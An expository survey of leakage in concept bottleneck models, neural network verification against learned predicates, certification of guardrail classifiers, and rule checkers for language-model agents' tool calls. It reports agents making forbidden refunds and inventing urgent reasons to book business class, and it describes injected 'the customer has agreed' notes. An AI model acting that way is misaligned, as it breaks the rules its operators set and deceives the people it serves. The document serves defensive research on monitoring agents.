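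Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent models do about as well as the true concept, since neither is trained in a way that pushes g to include information about the grade. Their figures suggest a slight advantage for the sequential model, which did at least as well as the true value for all ten concepts and, for one of them, had an error of 0.61 compared with 0.70. This is probably because the true values have only a few levels, while a predicted score varies continuously and can retain information from the image beyond the concept itself.

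The researchers also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird models. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the legs. They warn that the mapping tools may be poorly suited to such models. The labels may also explain the results. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could learn to recognize the species and infer the leg colour from it. A delivery company would create the same problem if it labeled every photograph taken outside a school "person in path".

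Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) described in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how information leaks through concept scores and found that natural remedies do not fully prevent the leakage. One of their examples has two input features and three concepts. Exactly one concept is true at a time, so the true concepts have only three possible combinations of values. But the scores vary continuously in two independent directions, as many as the input has, so they can contain a distorted copy of the whole input.

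A year later, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined why f predicts better when it learns from g's probabilities than when it learns from true concept labels. Training f on the probabilities corrupts the concept predictions, making them less accurate and corrections by hand less useful. One cause they identified is that the list of concepts is too short for the task. Their remedy passes only yes-or-no values to f and adds a separate channel for information the list lacks. It also lets each concept's prediction depend on the others, since concepts are often correlated.

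### Measuring leakage in bits

More recent work measures leakage with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In 2025, Parisini and colleagues distinguished two kinds of leakage, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines as follows, where Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it, and Y is the correct answer to the task.

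- *Concepts-task leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. If crows and ravens are equally common, the score for "black wings" reveals one bit about the species and the true label reveals none.
- *Interconcept leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for one concept reveals more about another concept than its own true value does. This would happen if the delivery robot's score for "gate closed" were 0.9 when a person stood near the closed gate and 0.8 when nobody did.

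Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for the whole set of concepts:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. The first term is the uncertainty of someone who has the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty of someone who also has the model's scores. For the two birds, the first is one bit and the second is zero. In practice, the researchers train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from both c and ĉ, and compare how well the two do.

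They tested the measure on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, 500 to 10,000 examples, and 50 or 200 concepts. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, a classifier based on decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information cannot be negative. In a preliminary test with a real joint model on artificial data, leakage fell as λ rose, as the theory predicts.

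The measure has not yet been validated on real images. A low value is weak evidence that nothing leaks, because the second classifier may fail to learn the pattern that f has learned. The measure also covers only information about the chosen answer, y. If y is the robot's speed, a score that reveals whether a resident is at home adds nothing to the total unless it helps predict the speed.

A *soft* concept passes its score to f, while a *hard* concept passes only "yes" or "no". A hard concept that is always right equals the true label, so it can't leak anything. But hard concepts can leak through their mistakes. If a detector wrongly reports "no black wings" for ravens but never for crows, f can use that error to identify ravens. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in hard concepts in their 2021 experiments, though it was weaker than in soft concepts.

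A concept that is wrong 3.4% of the time, the average on the bird dataset, can leak at most about 0.21 bits, because that is the uncertainty in whether it is wrong. Together, 112 such concepts can leak at most about 24 bits, and identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.6. Real errors are unlikely to follow a pattern that identifies the species, but 96.6% accuracy doesn't rule it out.

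### A bottleneck that did not hold

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each score to contain everything about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. A score that encoded the entire input would meet this requirement.

One way to reduce concept leakage is to penalize any variation in a concept's internal score that its true label doesn't explain. Training then pulls the score towards one fixed value for every image with the concept and another for every image without it. Crows and ravens both have black wings, so they would get nearly the same score for that concept.

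To test for leakage, the researchers left some known features out of the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts already explained. In the table, the second model passes only yes-or-no values to f, and the third uses the new penalty at its strongest setting. Shapes3D is a set of images of simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

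| | Ordinary bottleneck | Only yes-or-no values reach f | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: concept accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertainty removed about floor and wall colour | 18.1% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Uncertainty removed about orientation | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the shape | 100% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Birds: concept accuracy | 96.3% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Uncertainty removed about omitted attributes | 3.8% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
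| Accuracy on the species | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3D, all three models got every concept right, but the ordinary one also named every shape correctly, even though the listed concepts alone don't determine shape. Its scores must have contained information about shape. They also retained some information about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The second model's scores leaked about as much about the omitted features, but f received only the rounded values, so it couldn't use the leaked information.

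The evidence is weaker for photographs. The strong penalty removed only about a third of the measured leakage on the birds, and reduced it only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on varied images. They also found that with ordinary bottlenecks, correcting several concepts by hand could increase the error on the answer, as the raven example suggests.

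Some newer models, called *concept embedding models*, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which allows more leakage. Almudévar and colleagues credit Parisini and colleagues with making this criticism precise. When Almudévar and colleagues ran tests on simple images, concept embedding models leaked more than the ordinary bottleneck in three out of four comparisons. In one case, they leaked more than twice as much about a feature irrelevant to the task.

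### The case for letting information leak

The accuracy that the strict models lose is the starting point for Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage. People rarely manage to list every concept that a task needs. If the list for identifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. Information that the list omits then has to reach f by some route, or the model will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

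- The unnamed part of the representation holds the information about the answer that the named concepts lack.
- Whatever concerns a named concept stays in the component that a person changes when correcting it.

To encourage this, training adds a penalty for the errors f makes when the true concept labels replace the scores. This pushes the model to get the information it needs about black wings from the component named "black wings" and to keep all other information elsewhere.

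The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed neurons that f could use and was trained with the extra penalty. It classified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without those neurons. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model benefited more from manual corrections. Some leaky models trained without the penalty hardly responded to corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that leakage is harmless in general.

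Critics also say that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that they seldom define "interpretable" in a measurable way, which makes the claim "unfalsifiable". The leaky model does well by the usual measures. For each species, the researcher listed the five strongest inputs to f in the leaky and non-leaky models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra penalty, the leaky model's overlap with the non-leaky model fell to 2.01.

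This is a fair criticism of vague claims about interpretability, but it doesn't apply to a safety guarantee, which is a specific claim that the decision depends only on the named predicates. An engineer can test that claim by keeping the true labels fixed, changing something else in the scene, and checking whether the decision changes. The leaky bird model would presumably fail, since its unnamed neurons were added to change its answers. The comparison of the five strongest inputs doesn't settle the question either, because 500 weak inputs can together outweigh five strong ones.

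Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model whose hard concepts are always correct, because anyone who has the concept values and f can recompute each prediction exactly. An incomplete list doesn't determine the right answer, so the model makes more mistakes, but the reasons for them are visible.

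The argument about accuracy is stronger, because inaccuracy can also be dangerous. If the robot's speed depended only on "person in path" and "gate closed", it would drive into a dog. Adding "dog in path" would help, but the robot would still hit a pushchair that had rolled away from its owner. A sensible compromise is to give unnamed information its own channel, which the robot can use to drive while the shield reads only the named concepts. The 500 extra neurons work this way, and Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar channel for future work.

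### What leakage does to a guarantee

The effect depends on which component uses the scores. A shield built from a safety game, like the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, takes yes-or-no labels. Scores of 0.51 and 0.62 for "person in path" both round to "yes", so the robot stops in both cases. The rounding removes any additional information in the scores.

However, joint training can cause grounding errors. Suppose a robot often passes doorways that contain a dark shape, which is a person 60% of the time. If engineers train the labeler alone, its most accurate score for these frames is 0.60, which rounds to "person in path". Now suppose they train it jointly with a second part that learns to copy a human courier's speed. The courier walks past these doorways without slowing, but slows down in some other situations that also score 0.60. The second part can copy the courier in both cases only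 if their scores differ, so joint training pushes the scores apart.

Lowering the doorway score to 0.49 increases the average concept error from 0.673 to 0.697. With λ = 1, this lowers the total training loss if it reduces the error in copying the courier's speed by more than 0.024 per frame. These frames are then labeled "clear", although 60% of them contain a person, and the shield lets the robot drive on. Training could as easily have raised the score, with a similar increase in concept error, because the training objective does not include the 0.5 threshold.

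Published averages don't confirm or rule out shifts like this. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, joint training made the average concept error slightly worse on the x-rays and slightly better on the birds, but a shift that affects only doorways might not show up in such an average. Engineers can avoid this problem by training the labeler first and then freezing it. If they train it jointly, they need to measure its miss rate again afterwards on labeled hazards.

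A shield that uses the scores as probabilities is more exposed. In the method by Yang and colleagues, a score of 0.51 for "person in path" means that driving on is safe with probability 0.49. Suppose the policy chooses between driving and stopping with equal probability, and that the score 0.51 occurs only when a person really is there. The adjusted probability of driving on is then

(0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33.

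The labeler is never wrong after rounding, but the robot drives at the person a third of the time. With a score of 0.99 without leakage, it would do so about 1% of the time. Training the detectors separately, as Yang and colleagues did, removes the incentive for leakage. Conformal prediction, by contrast, keeps its coverage guarantee even when the scores contain leaked information.

Leaked information can still affect the agent's behavior through the policy, because a shield usually leaves several actions to choose from. Suppose designers let the robot's policy read only the scores for "person in path" and "gate closed", to hide the robot's location from it. If an empty street scores 0.03 for "person in path" and an empty archway scores 0.08, the policy can tell them apart and learn to prefer the archway, where the labeler misses people. Both scores round to "clear", so a runtime monitor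 would record the two places identically. This matters only if designers rely on the concepts to limit what the policy can act on, since a policy that receives the camera image already has this information.

There is little direct evidence about agents of this kind. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents in a simulated kitchen that act on predicted concepts. The agents earned about the same reward whether they were trained jointly or sequentially, which the paper treats as reassurance that the joint agents did not gain an unfair advantage by "hacking" their concept estimates. But the sequential agents also used unrounded scores, and the knee x-ray results suggest that sequential training can cause a little leakage too. A more informative comparison would give some agents only the rounded concepts and check whether their reward falls.

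## Checking perception with another learned network

Testing a labeler on a set of images measures how often it errs on those images. Some software can instead prove statements about a neural network for infinitely many inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of a yearly competition held by developers of these tools, in which eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems. The tools need the statement they are proving to be written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for what a stop sign looks like.

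### What a formula over pixels can express

The standard property is *robustness* to small changes. For a network f and one given photograph x*, it requires that

if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*), for every picture x,

where d is a distance, such as the largest change in any pixel. Suppose the photograph has 16 by 16 grey pixels and ε allows each to change by two brightness levels. The proof then covers up to about 10¹⁷⁹ pictures, far more than anyone could test.

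But robustness doesn't make the label right. A network that outputs "clear" for every picture is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of x*, so it no longer applies if the camera moves one step to the left, which changes most pixels by more than two levels.

A car's designers want the property "for every picture x, if x contains a stop sign, then f(x) = decelerate". The condition "f(x) = decelerate" is easy to write, but a formula for "x contains a stop sign" would have to capture every position, angle, shape and colour that a stop sign can have in an image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could write this formula could program a detector from it and would not need machine learning. The property also covers too many pictures, since most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera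 will ever record. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), most attempts to specify correctness rely on the idea of the inputs that a network will actually receive, and those have no formula either.

### A second network as the predicate

Xie and colleagues fill the gap with a second trained network, g, which they call a *specification network*. It has one job, such as detecting stop signs, and the property becomes:

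for every picture x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

A solver can check this because a neural network is itself a long formula:

1. Give every neuron a variable for its output. A common type of neuron outputs its weighted sum of inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its constraint is X = max(0, Σ w·X′), where the X′ are the outputs of the layer before.
2. Do this for both networks and make their inputs equal, so that they receive the same picture.
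3. Add the opposite of the property: g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate".
4. Search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the property holds for every picture. If there are some, the input values are a picture that breaks it.

For example, a camera might have two pixels, whose readings r and w lie between 0 and 1. The network g has one neuron, X = max(0, r + w − 1), and reports a sign if X is above 0.5, while f brakes if r is above 0.6. The solver could return r = 0.55 and w = 1, where g reports a sign and f does not brake. If the engineers lower f's threshold to 0.5, the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that f brakes whenever g reports a sign. A report from g requires r + w > 1.5, and w is at most 1, so r must be above 0.5.

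The search quickly gets harder as neurons are added, because each neuron can be in its zero case or its positive case. Fifty neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, although solvers rule out most of them in large groups.

Xie and colleagues built their checker on an existing tool, Marabou, which they had to extend because it could not handle questions about several networks. They ran 2,200 tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

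| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects a class, f outputs that class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved every time |
| If a picture resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. For the proved property, the pictures had 16 by 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and g had three layers of 5. The researchers think the low resolution explains why these proofs succeeded. There were many counterexamples because the networks had not been trained to satisfy any of the properties. The researchers wanted to show that existing tools can do this kind of check, not that it scales.

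A proof of this property is of little use without g's miss rate, because the property is trivially true if g never reports a sign.

The counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs. For the confidence property, g was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error marks a picture as unfamiliar. Without a condition on this error, the solver's counterexamples for digits were mostly random noise. Adding the condition made them look much more like real digits, which an engineer can learn something from.

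### Proofs over generated pictures

A specification network checks one decision at a time. To prove that an aircraft stays on a runway, engineers also need to know which images its camera will produce as it moves. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe these images mathematically, and that researchers use a trained image generator instead.

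*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator network to check a controller for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The generator produces pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The researchers trained it against a second network that learned to distinguish its pictures from simulator pictures, then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of the controller's 128 pixels.

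The analysis divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose for any values of the two extra numbers, and a model of the aircraft's motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. Following these steps through all the cells proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts within the edges with a fairly small heading error. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets near the centre within 16 seconds.

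The proof covers every picture that the generator can produce, so its value depends on which pictures the generator cannot produce. The generator's 10,000 training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. They were also reduced from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the problem tractable. After a first attempt, Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because extreme values gave pictures with odd artifacts. This was reasonable, but the proof covers fewer pictures as a result.

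To check the generator, the researchers computed the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can produce. This showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the centre line. The test can't detect weather or times of day missing from the training pictures, a problem the researchers left for future work.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object to the extra numbers because they have no physical meaning, so the verifier must allow a wide range for them and ends up considering far more pictures than the camera would produce. Their generator uses only the physical state, and they train it so that the controller acts on a generated picture as it would on the real one. On four simulated tasks, the computed bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower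 than with an older kind of generator. However, their generator makes only one picture for each state. On a real taxiway, a camera at the same position and heading may record a dash, a gap or a skid mark, and a proof about one of these pictures does not cover the others.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) goes further and trains the controller itself against a generator, to make it provably safe on generated pictures. This makes a proof easier to get, but it may also favour controllers that are safe only because of the generator's mistakes, much as the robot arm learned to open the drawer that its judge wrongly approved.

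### Concepts from a vision-language model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids the work of training a specification network for every predicate by taking its predicates from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and a picture's list is similar to the list for a fitting caption. The strength of the concept "metallic" in a picture is the similarity between the picture's list and the average of the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Rules can then compare concept strengths, as in "if the classifier outputs *truck*, wheels are stronger than ears".

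CLIP is too large to include in a proof, so the researchers learned a linear map from the classifier's internal activations to CLIP's. The proof needs only this map and the classifier's last layer, and the solver takes seconds. The researchers applied the method to an image classifier with ten classes and wrote 522 comparisons between concepts. On test pictures of trucks, for example, the comparisons mostly held, except those involving the concept "text".

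Mangal and colleagues had less success with proofs. They drew boxes around the internal activations that known pictures produce and tried to prove that the rules held everywhere inside. The rules held only in small regions, and some boxes without violations contained a single picture. They attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes, which include activations that no real picture produces.

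The researchers also say that the verification is sound only relative to the concept map. A proved rule means that when the classifier outputs "truck", its internal state, translated into CLIP's terms, is closer to "wheels" than to "ears", but the picture itself may not contain wheels. In one test, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP labeled the picture correctly, but it labeled the classifier's translated internal state "ship". The predicate repeated the classifier's mistake because it never received the picture.

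### Certifying filters for harmful text

Companies place *guardrail classifiers* around language models to block harmful text. People have probed these filters extensively, but failed attacks don't rule out others that would succeed. The stop-sign problem is worse for proofs about these filters because text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

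Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, move the question inside the classifier. Its last layer receives a list of numbers x, computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The text counts as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 known harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in it. Because z is a plain weighted sum, one corner has the lowest score:

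z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits in dimension i. Checking that corner settles the whole box.

They trained and tested three filters for toxic language, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For every filter, every box contained points that the filter would let through, whether they used single boxes or sets of smaller boxes around clusters, and at both thresholds they tried.

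A failing corner may not correspond to any real text. Suppose two harmful texts have the internal coordinates (1, 0) and (3, 2), the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. Their z values are 1 and 3, so both score well above 0.5. But the box around them has a corner at (1, 2), where z is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box has a hole even though the filter caught both texts. Kezins and colleagues reduce this effect by rotating their boxes to fit the data tightly, but they cannot turn a failing point back into text.

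They therefore checked the 10,000 texts directly and found some that each filter scored far below its threshold. This confirms that the gaps are real, but it also makes the proof less informative, because a single missed text inside a box gives the box a hole, and ordinary testing would have found that text. The filter built on Llama had caught all 100 harmful texts in its earlier test, so a larger test was needed to reveal its misses.

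A second method replaces the boxes with a smooth probability distribution fitted to the harmful points, and calculates what share of it the filter blocks:

| Filter built on | Share blocked at the balanced threshold | Share blocked at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |

The cautious threshold is low enough to catch every harmful text in a small test set. For BERT, it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts. Llama's two thresholds are the same.

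These certificates cover only the last layer and only toxicity. Kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts get no certificate. The region is also a poor approximation of harmful text in the largest model, where a single box contained only 23% of new harmful texts.

### Where the trust goes

Each of these proofs replaces a predicate that nobody can write down with something learned, so the result is again a conditional guarantee. In the stop sign example, the proof shows that f brakes whenever g detects a sign, so it guarantees braking at every sign only if g detects every sign. The engineers could not write down this kind of claim for f. They could check g against a third network, but then they would have to trust the third. According to this *regress argument*, a proof relative to a learned predicate moves the trust to that predicate. The chain stops only when someone tests a network's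 output against labels from another source, usually people.

Checking a perception network f against another learned network g can still be worthwhile. If f provably brakes whenever g detects a sign, then f can miss only signs that g also misses, so its miss rate on any mix of pictures is at most g's. This helps if g is easier to trust, and it may be, since it has one narrow task, doesn't have to run in the car, and could serve many cars. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply reference networks and test them far more thoroughly than each manufacturer could test its own. But if many cars are checked against the same g, they could all miss the signs it misses and still pass.

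Size is the harder problem. A solver has to handle both networks, so g must be small. But networks that recognize real street signs well have many more than the 15 hidden neurons used in the experiment.

A different reply relies on the two networks making independent errors. Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferably to give it a different design. A mistake that both networks share never appears as a counterexample, and f would pass perfectly against a copy of itself. A proof against a separately trained network is therefore better evidence that f misses few signs. The proof still bounds f's miss rate only by g's. The two rates don't multiply, unlike those of two independent detectors in a car that brakes whenever either one detects a sign.

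Engineers can also skip the proof, run both networks in the car, and have the car slow down whenever the networks disagree. If both are meant to detect the same thing, a disagreement means at least one is wrong. This check is useful, but it doesn't catch errors where both networks miss the same sign.

### How independent are two networks?

The best large-scale evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

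Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying the second network from another supplier therefore does not ensure independence, and the two networks' errors may become more similar as both improve.

This evidence bears only indirectly on stop signs. With a yes-or-no predicate, two networks that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues did not study image detectors either.

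Their experiment with models as judges is closer to the case of one network checking another. When one model graded the others against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and judged model against true answers. For a detector and its specification network, that means counting the real signs that both miss. At low miss rates, this takes the same very large samples as testing whether two sensors fail together.

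## Labels for text and tool calls in language-model agents

Companies now let customer-service language models look up orders, change bookings and send refunds. The model does this by making a *tool call*, a structured request to another program that contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Engineers who want to prove something about such an *agent* need predicates, as they did for the delivery robot, but the observation is now text. Ordinary code can read the parts of the text that have fixed fields, while labeling the conversation takes a learned labeler, usually another language model.

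### A refund policy with both kinds of predicate

Suppose a shop lets its agent make a refund only if the customer placed the order and the money goes back to the card that paid for it. Above €100, a manager must also have approved the refund. As a formula:

G(refund → own_order ∧ same_card ∧ (amount ≤ 100 ∨ approved)).

A few lines of code check "own_order", "same_card" and the amount by comparing the tool call with the order database, so these are *exact predicates*. The shop's managers reply in a chat window, so a model has to decide whether a reply counts as approval. This makes "approved" a *judged predicate*, like "the customer agreed" and "this message is abusive".

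A customer asks for a €480 refund on a laptop she says she sent back. The agent asks the manager, who replies that a refund is fine once the laptop is back in the warehouse. The laptop hasn't arrived, but the labeler labels the reply as approval, and the agent calls the refund tool.

| Predicate | Where the software reads it | Truth | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| own_order | Order database | Yes | Yes |
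| same_card | Tool call and order database | Yes | Yes |
| amount ≤ 100 | Tool call | No | No |
| approved | Manager's chat message | No | Yes |

With these labels the formula holds, so the checker allows the call, and the shop pays for a laptop it may never get back. The checker works correctly, because it uses only the last column.

If managers withhold approval from 500 large refund requests a month, and the labeler misreads 1% of their replies as approvals, the shop makes five unapproved refunds a month. An agent that asks the manager again after each refusal gives the labeler more replies to misread.

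The shop can remove the judged predicate by giving managers an approval button that writes the order number and the amount to a database. "Approved" then means that a matching record exists, which code can check. A manager may still press the button too early, but that is the manager's mistake, and the record shows who made it.

### Systems that check tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a checker called Agent-C and test it on a similar refund rule. In one simulated task, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to his PayPal account. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there, although its instructions forbade this.

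Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, its output and the relevant database entries. Before a new call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks the longer trace against the specification with an *SMT solver*. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula about things like numbers and text can be true. If the check fails, the model has to generate a different call. For refunds, the specification looks up how the customer paid, so his insistence doesn't affect the check. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

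On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without a guard, 74% when a language model judged each action, and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C is designed to ensure perfect compliance, so the completion rates are more informative.

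An exact predicate can still be a poor translation of the policy. The shop in this test also allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published specification only checks whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". On its own, that check would accept a stranger's gift card.

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) go further and prove the checker itself correct. They write the rules in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. Rules can refer to earlier events, for instance by requiring that a customer has already confirmed. They prove that the checker allows a call exactly when the call and its history satisfy the formula and no rule fails to evaluate. The last condition deals with missing data. If a rule blocks payments on frozen accounts and an account's status is missing, LeanGuard treats the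 gap as an error and refuses the call, whereas a careless program would conclude that the account isn't frozen.

The guarantee holds if the software reports the database faithfully and every consequential call passes through the checker. The researchers tested it with five versions of the language model Qwen on 278 simulated customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench:

- Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they made none, which the researchers point out is true by construction.
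- ToolSafe, a guard in which a learned model checks each call, left 22 runs with a forbidden call. Progent, in which a model writes the restrictions, left 36. Neither number differs significantly from 28.
- Task success was 72.7% without a guard and 70.9% with LeanGuard when it explained its refusals. In the retail tasks it fell by 7.9 percentage points.

In a separate test with simulated attacks, malicious instructions given directly to the agent succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. Part of this reduction came from permissions that let agents read records but not change them, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing records, their success rate stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

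### Where the customer's consent comes from

Many of LeanGuard's rules require the customer to confirm a change first. The system stores each confirmation as a record that covers one exact action and works only once. The proof covers how the checker uses these records but not how conversation becomes a record. In the tests, a separate model call simulated a confirmation screen by reading the proposed action and the dialogue and deciding whether the customer had agreed, so this working system has the same weak point as the refund example.

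The researchers had another model check the runs for broken rules, then audited the 88 flagged runs in which LeanGuard was in place and explained its refusals. Some flags came from incorrect confirmation records, including one that left out a limit the customer had set on the payment. In 32 of the runs, the reviewing model flagged a problem with the customer's consent to an action that LeanGuard had recorded as confirmed. The reviewing model read only the dialogue and could be wrong, so these 32 cases are disagreements between two models, not known errors.

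A real confirmation screen would make the predicate exact. LeanGuard already rejects claims of approval in tool output, so an attacker cannot authorize a payment by writing "the customer has agreed" in an order note.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this precaution by labeling values by their source. It analyzes an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan extracts an email address from chat messages, the address is labeled "untrusted" wherever the plan uses it, and a rule can forbid sending money to an untrusted recipient. No model has to judge whether the address looks suspicious. Such a check would reject a customer's message that the manager has approved her refund, but it would accept an ambiguous reply from the manager, because the manager did write it.

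### Letting a model read the text

Some procedures depend on text that nobody has turned into records. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for this case. Like Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, it solves a game between the agent and its environment, and it also suggests which tool call would bring the task closer to completion.

One example is a company's travel manual. Employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 kilometres, and may fly business class only if they have an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Before the agent starts, a labeler turns the employee's request into a structured event with an origin, a destination, a class and a yes-or-no value for "urgent". When a tool returns free text about the distance, the labeler picks one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", and everything after that is deterministic.

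Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. MENTOR blocks this by taking "urgent" from the employee's request instead of from the agent, but it can't detect whether the employee is exaggerating.

The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task:

| Test domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
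|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

These gains are useful but far from the 100% expected if every label and formula were right and every agent finished its tasks. The results depended on the labeler. Small open models did poorly, although one worked well after further training on labels from a larger model. A language model also translated each manual into formulas, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove the translation correct.

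### Judging the answer itself

A support agent can also do harm by what it writes. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, split the job of catching this into two parts. A language model judges simple predicates about a request and a draft answer, such as "the request is harmful". A program in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language underlying DeepProbLog, then combines them. For each predicate, the software compares the probabilities that the model's next word is "True" or "False":

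p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

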